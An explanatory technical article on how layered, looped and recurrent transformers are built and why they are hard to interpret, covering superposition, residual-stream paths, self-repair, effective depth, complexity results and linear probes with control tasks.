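# Interpreting and controlling deep, layered and recurrent neural networks

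## How deep and recurrent networks are built

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers that no programmer wrote. Its developers lay out a series of simple arithmetic operations, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers in them, called weights or parameters, until the outputs fit a large body of examples. The developers end up with billions of weights and no account of what they do. Interpretability researchers try to explain what the weights do by examining the network's internals. In related work, researchers try to adjust a trained network by changing its internals, or to build one that cannot perform certain computations. Long computations make all of this harder, and developers lengthen them by stacking many layers or by running the same layers repeatedly.

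### Layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers or close relatives. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Each vector has 5,280 entries in Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion parameters introduced in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025).

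The vectors then go through a series of layers, which many papers call blocks. Each layer has an attention sublayer and a feedforward sublayer. The attention sublayer computes, for each token, a weighted mixture of information from that token and the ones before it. This is the only place in a transformer where information moves between tokens. The feedforward sublayer processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix that widens it, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return it to its original size. In Huginn, the widened vector has 17,920 entries, which are the layer's neurons. Everything the network computes along the way is an activation. Activations vary with the input, unlike weights, which are fixed after training.

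Each sublayer computes a change to the incoming vector and adds it, so that x becomes x + f(x). Starting from the token's first vector x₀, the state after three sublayers is x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₁) + f₃(x₂). Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum for every later layer to use, unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

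The sum invites a simple kind of bookkeeping, in which an analyst splits the final vector into one term per sublayer and asks which terms favoured the answer. Two things complicate it. Every term depends on all the terms before it, so removing one changes the rest. Real models also rescale their vectors. Most transformers rescale only the copy that enters f, but Huginn rescales the sum as well, after each sublayer:

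x̂ = n₂(x + Attn(n₁(x))), and then n₄(x̂ + MLP(n₃(x̂))),

where each n is a normalisation step, Attn the attention sublayer and MLP the feedforward one. Geiping and colleagues found that most arrangements worked about equally well in small models, but that the large recurrent model would not train without this one. In such a model an early contribution shrinks or grows at every later step, and the bookkeeping has to follow the scale factors too.

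### Three kinds of recurrence

A plain transformer runs each layer once per token. A recurrent network applies a set of weights, then applies the same weights again to the result. Recurrent designs differ in which weights they reuse and what they carry forward.

Recurrence over the sequence is the oldest design still in use. A recurrent neural network reads one token at a time and updates a hidden state, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), using the same f at every position. The hidden state is all the network keeps of the earlier text. State-space models also carry a state from token to token, but their update is linear in that state, hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ, so training can process many positions in parallel. Developers now mix such layers with ordinary attention. In *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, Sebastian Raschka counts 34 layers of Kimi Delta Attention, which updates a running state of fixed size, and 11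 layers that look back at stored tokens.

A looped transformer, also known as a recurrent-depth transformer, applies recurrence over depth. It sends each token's vector through the same stack of layers several times before producing an output. The residual stream at every token position carries over from one pass to the next, and attention moves information between tokens on each pass.

Every text generator is also recurrent over its own outputs. It produces a token, appends it to the text and runs all its layers again on the longer text. In chain of thought, where a model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer, this loop carries the reasoning. Each token conveys little information. Huginn's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so one choice of token conveys at most 16 bits, while the vector behind it contains 5,280 numbers. A later token can also draw on the activations of earlier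 ones through attention, but only from the same layer, so layer 5 of a plain transformer has no access to what layer 40 computed for the previous token. That result can reach the lower layers only through the choice of a token, which a human can read.

A designer can pass more information from one token to the next by feeding the hidden state itself back as input. Raschka, who writes about language-model architecture, describes one such design from August 2026, the Full-bandwidth Transformer. It uses a learned gate to combine the previous token's final hidden state with the newly chosen token's vector, and starts the next run from the mixture. Looping over depth and feeding back hidden states both allow latent reasoning, which is computation in several steps that never appears as text. Both still allow reasoning in text. Huginn, for example, can write a chain of thought like any other language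 model, with extra passes before each token.

Older papers use "recursive neural network" for a different kind of network, which processes a tree, such as the grammatical parse of a sentence, from the bottom up. It applies the same weights at every node to merge the vectors of the branches below, so the shape of the input tree determines the order of the computation.

### A looped model, unrolled

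Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues proposed the looped design in *Universal Transformers* (2018). Their model applies a single layer repeatedly. In one version, a small trained function produces a halting probability for each token at each step. The model adds up each token's probabilities and stops updating the token once the sum exceeds a threshold or the token reaches a maximum number of steps. Some tokens therefore get more computation than others.

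Huginn repeats a group of layers and keeps separate ones for the way in and the way out. Two opening layers, the prelude, turn the text into vectors e. Four layers form the recurrent core R. Two closing layers, the coda, turn the core's last state into next-token probabilities. The core starts from random noise s₀ and computes

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

for as many passes as the user chooses. At the start of each pass a learned matrix takes the state and e side by side, 10,560 numbers for each token, and maps them back to 5,280.

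*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists a run's layer applications in order, which makes a run with 16 passes look like a very deep plain network. Applications 1 and 2 are the prelude, 3 to 6 are the first pass through the core, 7 to 10 are the second, 63 to 66 are the sixteenth, and 67 and 68 are the coda. The total is 2 + 4×16 + 2 = 68 layer applications, and with 32 passes it is 132. The model has eight layers' worth of weights in both cases. Application 7 uses the same weights as application 3, but its activations differ because it works on a different state.

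Geiping and colleagues explain starting from noise by comparison with gradient descent, which begins at an arbitrary point and improves it in small steps, using the data at each one. If the core received e only at the start, they argue, the process would not be stable, since its result would depend only on where it began. Supplying e on every pass and varying the starting point pushes the model to reach the same final state from anywhere, ideally a fixed point, which a further pass leaves unchanged. The training procedure also draws the number of passes at random, with an average of about 32 and occasional much longer runs, and sends corrections back through only the last eight. As a result, the user can choose the number of passes after training. The best choice depends on the task. Raschka notes that Huginn's scores on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, level off after about eight passes,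 while school mathematics and programming problems benefit from more.

Two other open models loop their entire stack. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs 22 layers twice, so the 23rd layer application reuses the weights of layer 1. According to Raschka, its developers tried further passes and found that they brought small gains but slowed training and made optimisation less stable. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times. It has a learned exit gate, similar to the Universal Transformer's approach, that can select the output of an earlier pass, but the released code computes all four passes before selecting one.

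### GLM-5.4 and the case for looping

On 23 November 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.4, its first flagship model with looped layers. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026), reported that Z.ai took its existing GLM-5, a model of about 750 billion parameters, and trained it further so that 28 of its layers run twice. GLM-5 has 78 layers by the count of the research firm SemiAnalysis. If GLM-5.4 keeps them all, it performs 106 layer applications per token, about a third more than its predecessor. (Press reports, which OpenAI has not confirmed, put looped layers in GPT-6 Astra as well.)

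| Model | Distinct layers | Layers in the loop | Passes | Layer applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 8 | 4 | 16 (or 32) | 68 (or 132) |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| GLM-5.4 | 78, if unchanged from GLM-5 | 28 | 2 | 106, on the same assumption |

Z.ai claims that GLM-5.4 matches models with two to three trillion parameters. When it announced the model, it had not published complete benchmark tables or the weights, which it promised to release after further safety work, and no outsider had checked the comparison. Nobody outside the company can examine the model's activations until the weights are released.

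The evidence on looping is better for smaller models. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, trained plain and looped transformers with the same number of layer applications. In their larger configuration, a plain 24-layer model scored 18.60 on questions that test remembered facts and 34.62 on "reasoning primitives", small exercises such as following a variable through a chain of assignments. A model with 12 layers run twice scored 15.31 and 41.22. A third model, with four opening layers, four layers run four times and four closing layers, scored 17.00 and 39.88, and Kapl and colleagues judged this design the best of their looped models overall. All six looped models in the study scored lower on remembered facts than the plain model of equal depth. The reasoning gain appeared only in looped models that kept about half of the distinct layers. A plain 12-layer model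 also scored 35.42 on the reasoning exercises, slightly above the 24-layer one, so the test doesn't cleanly measure depth.

Z.ai also says that more parameters help memory and more computation helps reasoning. *카파시의 질문 "검색하는 AI는 아무것도 쌓지 않는다"*, a column in the Korean outlet OhmyNews, relays the company's figures from a trial in which looping raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 19.17 to 30.42 with about 10% more training computation.

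Developers disagree about whether it is better to train a looped model from scratch or to convert a finished plain model into one. Z.ai says that looped models trained from scratch did worse than plain ones at equal computation, and that conversion worked better. The Nanbeige team found that training from scratch worked better than conversion. *SMELT*, a September 2026 study that Raschka summarises, estimated from fitted curves that looped models need 6.8 to 18% less training computation than plain ones to reach the same error. The teams used models of different sizes and layouts, so all of these results may hold for the models each team tested.

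Looping also increases memory use. Attention relies on vectors, called keys and values, that each layer computes for a token and stores for use with later tokens. A looped layer produces new ones on each pass, so Nanbeige needs as much storage as a plain 44-layer model. Its developers tried sharing one store between both passes, but the model got worse. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which trained a looped model with three passes, reports that merging the stores of all passes failed outright. The likely reason is that the same layer, with the same weights, represents different things on different passes, which also matters for interpreting these models. As a compromise, the two passes in GLM-5.4 share the stored vectors for distant text and keep separate ones for the most recent text.

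A looped transformer can give later passes less weight than the first. In *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026), every pass after the first adds αf(x) instead of f(x), with one learned number α for attention and another for the feedforward sublayer. When α is near zero, the pass hardly changes the state. GLM-5.4 adjusts the size of the update for each token, according to *Yapay zekâda ezber bozan mimari* on the Turkish site DonanımHaber. Z.ai is also studying whether to give hard tasks more passes than easy ones, and Inc. Russia reports that Z.ai's next looped model will be considerably larger.

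### Reading, changing and restricting a network

An outsider or a developer can try to do three things with such a network. The first is to read a state, which means taking an activation, such as Huginn's sᵢ after the fifth pass, and working out what it represents without changing the run. It might represent the grammatical number of the subject or a partial sum.

To change a state, an engineer overwrites or shifts an activation during the run and observes the effect on the output. An engineer can also change the weights. In a looped model, an engineer can replace an activation on the fifth pass alone, whereas an edit to a weight in the core affects every pass.

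Restricting a network means deciding, before or during training, what it will be able to compute. A developer might force most of the weights to zero so that few connections remain to interpret, limit how strongly a loop can amplify its own state, or cap the number of steps between one piece of readable text and the next.

People who work on steering language models often say they can control a model when they can produce an intended change in its behaviour without much damage to the rest. Control theory uses a narrower definition, under which a system is controllable if, for any two states, some sequence of inputs takes it from one to the other in finite time. The linear system hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ with n state variables is controllable in this sense exactly when the matrix [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n. A network can have either property without the other. It may satisfy the formal condition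 through input sequences that nobody could find or would ever type. An engineer may also be able to change a network's tone reliably by adding one vector to its residual stream, even though no input reaches vast regions of its state space.

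## Structural properties that make layered networks hard to interpret

Anyone with a network's weights can run it on any input and record every activation exactly. Researchers still cannot explain how most language models reach most of their answers, partly because of the models' architecture. Some obstacles exist even in a network with one hidden layer. Others appear when many layers write to one residual stream, or when the same layers run repeatedly.

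### Superposition

Many neurons in large language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This makes them harder to interpret than neurons that respond to one recognisable thing, such as French text or the name of a city. Neurons of the second kind seem to be rare, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). The paper proposes that polysemantic neurons result from superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

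The activation is then a sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by that feature's value. To read one feature, a later layer can take the inner product of the activation with the feature's direction. The reading is exact if all the directions are at right angles. If they overlap, every other feature present adds some interference.

A case with three features in two dimensions, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through in their survey, is small enough to compute by hand. The three directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart:

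w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

The inner product of any two feature directions is −1/2. The raw reading of feature 1 is therefore f₁ − ½(f₂ + f₃), and the other two readings follow the same pattern. A ReLU, a common nonlinear function, then replaces any negative readings with zero.

| Feature values | Stored vector | Raw readings | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
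| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | (0.75, 0.43) | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that appears alone is recovered exactly. When two features are present at full strength, each is recovered at half strength, and a feature at half strength disappears if another is present at full strength. All three features at full strength produce the same vector as no features, so no method of reading the vector can distinguish the two cases.

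This arrangement works well when features are rare. If each feature is present on 5% of tokens, independently of the others, exactly one is present on 13.5% of tokens and two or more on only 0.7%. Elhage and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a positive overlap of about 0.31, which a ReLU doesn't remove, so the trained network subtracts a small constant from each reading. This removes weak interference but also shrinks the true values.

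Large networks have far more room. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, although the overlap cannot fall to zero. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, Shi and colleagues give a classical lower bound on the largest overlap between any two:

√((d − m) / (m(d − 1))).

The bound is exactly 1/2 for three directions in two dimensions, and about 0.014 for a million features in Huginn's 5,280 dimensions. A trained model may have much larger overlaps, since the bound only describes the best possible arrangement.

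Because of superposition, a linear probe could score poorly on a feature that the network stores well, so it is risky to conclude from a poor score that the feature is absent. Suppose a network stores two on/off features in one number, h = f₁ − f₂. When the features are rare, a nonlinear probe that checks the sign of h recovers both almost perfectly, because it fails only when both are present. Shi and colleagues show that a linear probe can explain at most half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are.

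Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, so they are weaker evidence of it than they first appear. If a network stores two features in perpendicular directions that lie at 45 degrees to its two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features' directions don't overlap. Random initialisation can also leave several features on one neuron, even in a network with enough dimensions to represent each feature separately. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model. The most direct evidence they cite from language models is a study by Liu and colleagues, whose toy model predicts that loss is proportional to 1/m, where m is the network's width. Liu and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.91 across open models, close to the predicted 1. However, they examined superposition only in the final output matrix,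 so the match is only weak evidence about the middle layers.

A network needs more dimensions to compute with overlapping features than to store them. Shi and colleagues summarise a theorem by Adler and Shavit about networks of fixed depth and precision. If only a few on/off features are present at a time, storing d′ of them takes on the order of log d′ dimensions. An architecture that can compute any chosen list of d′ pairwise ANDs (outputs that are on when both of two inputs are on) needs a width on the order of √(d′ log d′). For a million features, ignoring constant factors, that is about 20 dimensions for storage and about 4,500 for computation.

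It is less certain whether training finds such shared computations. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. This network did better than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the others. Bhagat and colleagues later traced the advantage to a linear term accidentally added to the task, and the advantage disappeared when they removed the term. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network on the corrected task with a loss that weights large errors more heavily. In their network, each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron helped compute ten to twelve features. Small networks can therefore learn to compute several features with the same neurons, but the training loss affects whether they do.

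Researchers try to undo superposition with sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Even if this works at one layer, researchers still have to work out where each feature came from and which later computations use it.

### Paths through the residual stream

At every sublayer, information can pass through the computation f or go around it in the running sum. After two sublayers the state is

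x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₀ + f₁(x₀)).

Information from x₀ can reach this state by four routes: around both sublayers, through f₁ alone, through f₂ alone, or through f₁ and then f₂. Each additional sublayer doubles the number of routes, so n sublayers give 2ⁿ. A transformer with 12 layers has 24 sublayers and 16,777,216 routes. This count is too low because an attention sublayer can also bring in information from any earlier token.

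This way of counting comes from research on image recognition. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) trained a 110-layer image classifier made of 54 residual modules, then deleted modules one at a time without retraining. Deleting most modules had no noticeable effect on accuracy, and deleting those that reduce the image's resolution lowered it only modestly. They ran the same test on a 15-layer VGG network, an older design in which every layer receives only the output of the layer before. Deleting any one layer reduced that network's accuracy to chance.

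The number of paths may explain why the residual network tolerates deletions better than VGG. Deleting one of its 54 modules leaves 2⁵³ paths, half the original number, whereas VGG has only one path, which any deletion breaks. With ten modules deleted, 2⁴⁴ paths remained and the network still classified about 80% of the images correctly. Error also rose gradually when Veit and colleagues shuffled the modules, which put some late-stage processing before the early stages.

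More than 95% of the paths through the 54-module network cross between 19 and 35 modules. Shorter paths matter more for training, because the correction signal that adjusts the weights shrinks exponentially with the number of modules it crosses. Veit and colleagues calculated that most of this signal came from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep. In *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016), a 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each module had an error rate of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Two 110-layer networks with as many parameters had error rates of 6.61% and 6.37%. So, at least on small images, a network with a few wide modules could perform about as well as one with many narrow modules.

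Path counts can mislead if an analyst treats the paths as separate calculations. In the formula above, f₂ receives the sum of x₀ and f₁(x₀). If x₀ were 3, f₁(x₀) were −2 and f₂ were a ReLU, the result would be ReLU(1) = 1. Applying the ReLU to each number separately and adding the results gives 3. The paths therefore interact wherever they meet at a nonlinear function, so adding up their separate effects doesn't give the network's output.

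### Redundancy and self-repair

Researchers often test a component's importance by ablation. They remove the component's output, or replace it with its output on another prompt, and measure how much the network's answer changes. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) showed that a language model's answer may hardly change even when the ablated component is important.

One study examined a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. It measured each sublayer's importance in two ways. For the direct effect, the researchers applied the final output projection to the sublayer's output alone and recorded how much it raised the score of the model's preferred answer. For the total effect, they ablated the sublayer and recorded how far that score fell. They expected the total effect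 to be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablation also removes input that later layers might need, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

The cause was a change in later layers. In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and the direct effect of attention layer 20 grew. Later feedforward sublayers, which normally lower the preferred answer's score, lowered it less after the ablation. Suppose a layer adds 2.0 to the answer's score. If, after its removal, another attention layer adds 1.0 more and the feedforward sublayers subtract 0.5 less, the score falls by only 0.5, so the ablation measures only a quarter of the layer's contribution.

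This behaviour is called self-repair. McGrath and colleagues found it in a model trained without dropout, a technique that encourages redundancy by switching off random parts of a network during training. Rushing and Nanda also studied the effect in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). It is unclear whether the later layer restores only the lost contribution to the answer or also the features that the ablated layer would have supplied to other layers. McGrath and colleagues say that settling this would require ablating several components at once.

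Normalisation can partly offset an ablation even when no later layer compensates for it. Suppose the final vector is the sum of two perpendicular parts, one of length 3 from the ablated component and one of length 4 from everything else. The whole vector has length 5, so rescaling it to length 1 reduces the second part to length 0.8. Without the ablated component, the second part is rescaled to length 1 instead, so everything else in the network has a 25% larger effect on the output.

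If two components can each stand in for the other, removing either one changes little, but removing both may break the behaviour. A researcher who tests components one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Testing combinations soon requires many more tests, since a model with 80 layers has 160 sublayers, which form 12,720 pairs and 669,920 groups of three.

Layers also counteract one another without any ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Adjacent layers averaged about −0.2 over roughly 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. If the two contributions are equally long, the second cancels a fifth of the first. Layers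 further apart did not oppose each other in this way.

The pattern appeared in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. It develops during training. OLMo 7B had no consistent opposition after 5% of its training but had begun to show it after 21%. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer proposes features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. Consistent with this, tokens whose meaning depends heavily on context trigger more corrections. In Llama 3.1 8B, a line break triggered 12.4 corrections on average, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". A feature that an analyst finds after layer 10 may be largely gone after layer 11, so finding it once doesn't show that later layers can use it.

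### How models use their depth

Layers at different depths tend to do different things. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) describes four stages of inference. Early layers combine word pieces into larger units (detokenization), the next layers build up features of the text (feature engineering), later ones turn these features into candidates for the next token (prediction ensembling), and the last ones suppress the weaker candidates (residual sharpening). The models tested tolerated skipping a middle layer or swapping two adjacent ones, but skipping a layer near the start or end did the most damage.

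In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) asked whether later layers build on intermediate results from earlier ones. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 70B and ten school mathematics problems. They ran each problem normally, then again with one layer skipped, and measured how much every later layer's contribution changed as a fraction of its normal size. They kept the largest change over all tokens and problems so that a rarely used connection would still show up.

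Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of a network changed later layers substantially, and much more than skipping one in the second half did. Skipping late layers still changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping earlier ones. When they skipped layers only on earlier tokens and measured the effect on later tokens, the second half had almost no influence, apart from a few layers at the very top. Using the logit lens, they also found that intermediate predictions started to resemble the final one about halfway through the network. They conclude that the second half mostly refines the prediction for the current token and computes little that later tokens reuse.

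Self-repair cannot easily explain the weak influence of the late layers. A later layer that compensated for a skipped one would change its own contribution, and the experiment would measure that change as a strong influence. Growth in the residual stream might explain part of the weak influence. The stream's norm increases as layers add to it, so removing one late contribution barely alters the direction of the vector that the next layers receive.

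Harder problems didn't draw on deeper layers either. Csordás and colleagues gave each layer an importance eₗ, based on its effect on later computations, and calculated a depth score:

d = Σ l·eₗ / Σ eₗ,

where l is the layer's number. The score rises when a model relies more on its later layers. It stayed flat across the difficulty levels of a set of competition mathematics problems, and across questions that need different numbers of linked facts. They used 20 examples per level. In an arithmetic problem, the numbers needed for later steps stopped mattering at about the same layer as those for earlier steps. If the model worked through the steps in order, layer by layer, the later numbers should have mattered for longer.

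A deeper model may do much the same work as a shallower one in smaller steps. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the activations of every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B from every layer of the much smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth, such as the midpoint of each model, matched best. An analyst who locates a function in one layer of a deep model may therefore have found only part of it, with the rest spread over neighbouring layers.

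*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) extends this finding to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to write long chains of thought. It reports that models underuse their depth regardless of size, training or task, and says that measures of effective depth need better validation.

Depth can be useful even when models underuse it. Csordás and colleagues compared 132 open base models and found that deeper ones generally performed better, even after controlling for other factors related to scale. Earlier researchers had removed half of a model's layers with little effect on a test of general knowledge, but removing them harmed its performance in mathematics.

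Training also influences how a model uses its layers. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, later steps of a calculation did use deeper layers. The effect was strongest in MoEUT, a looped design, and in models trained to predict only the answers, not the questions. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in its training data, MoEUT scored 63% when it learned only the answers and 36% when it also had to predict the questions. The plain transformer scored 48% and 41%, respectively. One possible reason is that questions are hard to predict, so a model that must predict them uses some of its layers to do so.

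### Shared weights

A looped transformer has fewer weights to explain, but it uses each weight in the loop several times. When Huginn runs its core 16 times, a weight in the core may do something different on the tenth pass than on the first.

Some designs give a layer a signal that identifies the current pass, along with the changed state. The Universal Transformer adds such a signal, while Huginn's developers tried one and dropped it (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*). Any difference in what a Huginn layer does from pass to pass must therefore come from the state and the text.

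Weight sharing also makes ablation less precise. Removing one sublayer from a plain network leaves half of its paths, but removing the weights of one sublayer in Huginn's core removes all 16 of its applications and leaves one path in 65,536. An analyst cannot determine from the resulting damage in which passes the sublayer mattered. That requires ablating its activations one pass at a time, and later passes through the same weights may then compensate.

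A shared layer may have fewer distinct roles than passes. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo et al., 2026) compared attention patterns, which record how much each token draws on each earlier one, across eight passes of looped models including Huginn and Ouro. A layer's pattern on one pass most closely resembled its own pattern on other passes. In models whose states settle as the loop repeats, a description of the settled behaviour might cover most passes, and only the first few would need separate study. Ouro's states, however, keep drifting, and its attention patterns become inconsistent in later passes. The evidence covers only attention, so a layer with a stable pattern could still carry different information from one pass to the next.

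Recurrence over the sequence produces a kind of superposition in time. A recurrent network that must repeat each input after a delay of τ steps has to store both the identity and the age of each feature. With d features, it needs to keep d(τ + 1) combinations of feature and age distinct in one hidden state, and an analyst may need to look for the same feature along a different direction at each age. In experiments summarised by Shi and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues trained networks with a two-dimensional hidden state on this task. The solutions they analysed kept five features with no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two, and one with longer delays. Depending on the set-up, only 8% to 54% of the trained networks arranged their features as in the analysed solutions.

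### The formal cost of explanation

Complexity theorists study how the computation needed to explain a network grows with its size, whatever method the analyst uses. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies networks with binary inputs and a single binary output. One kind of explanation it considers is a sufficient reason, which is a set of inputs whose current values guarantee the output regardless of the other inputs.

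Checking a sufficient reason is easy for a single threshold unit. Suppose a unit turns on when 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ is at least 3, and all three inputs are on. To test whether x₁ alone is sufficient, we give the other inputs the values that make the sum lowest, which here means turning both off. The sum is still 3, so x₁ is sufficient. One check is enough because each input raises or lowers the sum by a fixed amount.

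In a network with hidden layers, turning an input off may lower the output under one setting of the other inputs and raise it under another. Trying every setting of 40 free inputs would take about 1.1 trillion runs. Barceló and colleagues proved that checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete for networks with hidden layers, which means that no method is fast on every network unless P = NP. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is easy for a single unit, but for these networks it belongs to a class that theorists believe is harder still. They also compared how hard it is, in networks of different depths, to find the fewest inputs that must change to flip the output. Deeper networks fell into higher levels of a hierarchy of difficulty. The result separates networks only if their depths differ enough and the levels are distinct, and nobody has proved that the levels are distinct.

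Finding circuits is hard for similar reasons. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) studies searches such as finding the smallest set of neurons that reproduces a network's output on a given input. It proves that many of these searches are intractable in general, and that several remain intractable even when an approximate answer is acceptable. Some more modest searches are feasible. An efficient algorithm can find a circuit that reproduces the output and contains at least one indispensable neuron, although the circuit may be much larger than necessary.

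These theorems concern the worst case. Theorists prove them by constructing networks whose weights encode a hard puzzle, so that explaining the network would solve the puzzle. A network trained on ordinary text may not encode any such puzzle. Boolean satisfiability is NP-complete, yet engineers routinely solve large practical instances because those instances have structure that an algorithm can exploit. Analysts can also settle for a circuit that is larger than the smallest one, or that works only on typical inputs. But no theorem shows that trained language models are easy to explain, and self-repair is one reason why testing their components one by one can give wrong results.

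### Size, depth and recurrence

Superposition can arise without depth or recurrence. It depends on how many useful features there are relative to a layer's dimensions and how often those features occur together. The wider layers of a larger model may not give each feature more room. When Elhage and colleagues doubled the width of a toy network that had many more features than dimensions, it stored twice as many features, so each had about as much room as before.

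Depth multiplies the paths through a network. Self-repair and correction between layers also need depth, since one layer has to respond to another, but depth doesn't guarantee them. GPT-2 and the Phi models have many layers but no systematic correction between neighbouring layers, and the small models that Csordás and colleagues trained on mathematics used their depth differently from Llama. Training determines much of how a deep network behaves, so a finding about one model may not hold for another with the same number of layers. Formal hardness begins with the first hidden layer and grows with the number of inputs and neurons, and for some questions it also grows with further depth.

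A recurrent network uses each weight in several calculations. If it carries a state along the text, that state must also store the age of each feature. Looping also creates the same difficulties as depth. With 16 passes, Huginn has 136 sublayer applications, as many as a plain 68-layer transformer, and 2¹³⁶ paths through them. It has far fewer weights to study than that transformer, but just as many activations to explain in every run.

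## Reading each layer with probes and lenses

The simplest tools for interpreting a network's activations take the state after a single layer and predict something from it, such as the part of speech of the current word or the token the model will produce next.

### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of an activation's entries can predict a chosen property. For a property with two values, such as singular and plural, the probe computes

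p = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the activation, w is a vector of weights, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability.

To build a probe, a researcher runs the network on labelled text and records the activation at one layer for every labelled word. The researcher then uses most of this data to choose the w and b that best match the labels, and measures the probe's accuracy on the rest. The network's own weights stay fixed.

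Suppose that activations have two entries, and that the training data contain two plural nouns, at (3, 1) and (2, 2), and two singular nouns, at (1, 2) and (0, 1). A quick way to fit a probe is to subtract the average singular activation, (0.5, 1.5), from the average plural one, (2.5, 1.5), which gives w = (2, 0). Setting b = −3 puts the boundary halfway between the averages. The probe then classifies two of these three held-out nouns correctly:

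| Held-out activation | True label | w·h + b | Probability of plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.2, 0.5) | plural | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| (0.9, 3.0) | singular | −1.2 | 0.23 |
| (1.2, 1.0) | plural | −0.6 | 0.35 |

The researcher repeats this at every layer, with a new w and b each time, and plots accuracy against depth. If accuracy rises from 60% at layer 5 to 95% at layer 20, the property has become easier to read with a weighted sum. It may already have been present at layer 5 in a form that only a nonlinear probe could detect, or attention may have brought it in from another token after layer 5.

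### Control tasks

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. If "walk" is usually a verb in the training data, the probe can learn to output "verb" whenever it detects the word "walk", even if the network doesn't represent parts of speech. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes checking for this with a control task, in which the researcher assigns every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and relabels the text to match. "Walk" might then be labelled a preposition wherever it appears. Because the labels are random, the network is unlikely to represent them, so a probe that predicts them well has probably memorised them. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

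They tested many kinds of probe on ELMo, an earlier language model. Linear probes were fairly selective, but probes with hidden layers had very low selectivity at commonly used settings, even when their accuracy on the real task was similar. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units, training on less data or penalising large weights made them more selective. Researchers still use the method. For example, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applied it to part-of-speech labels in African languages.

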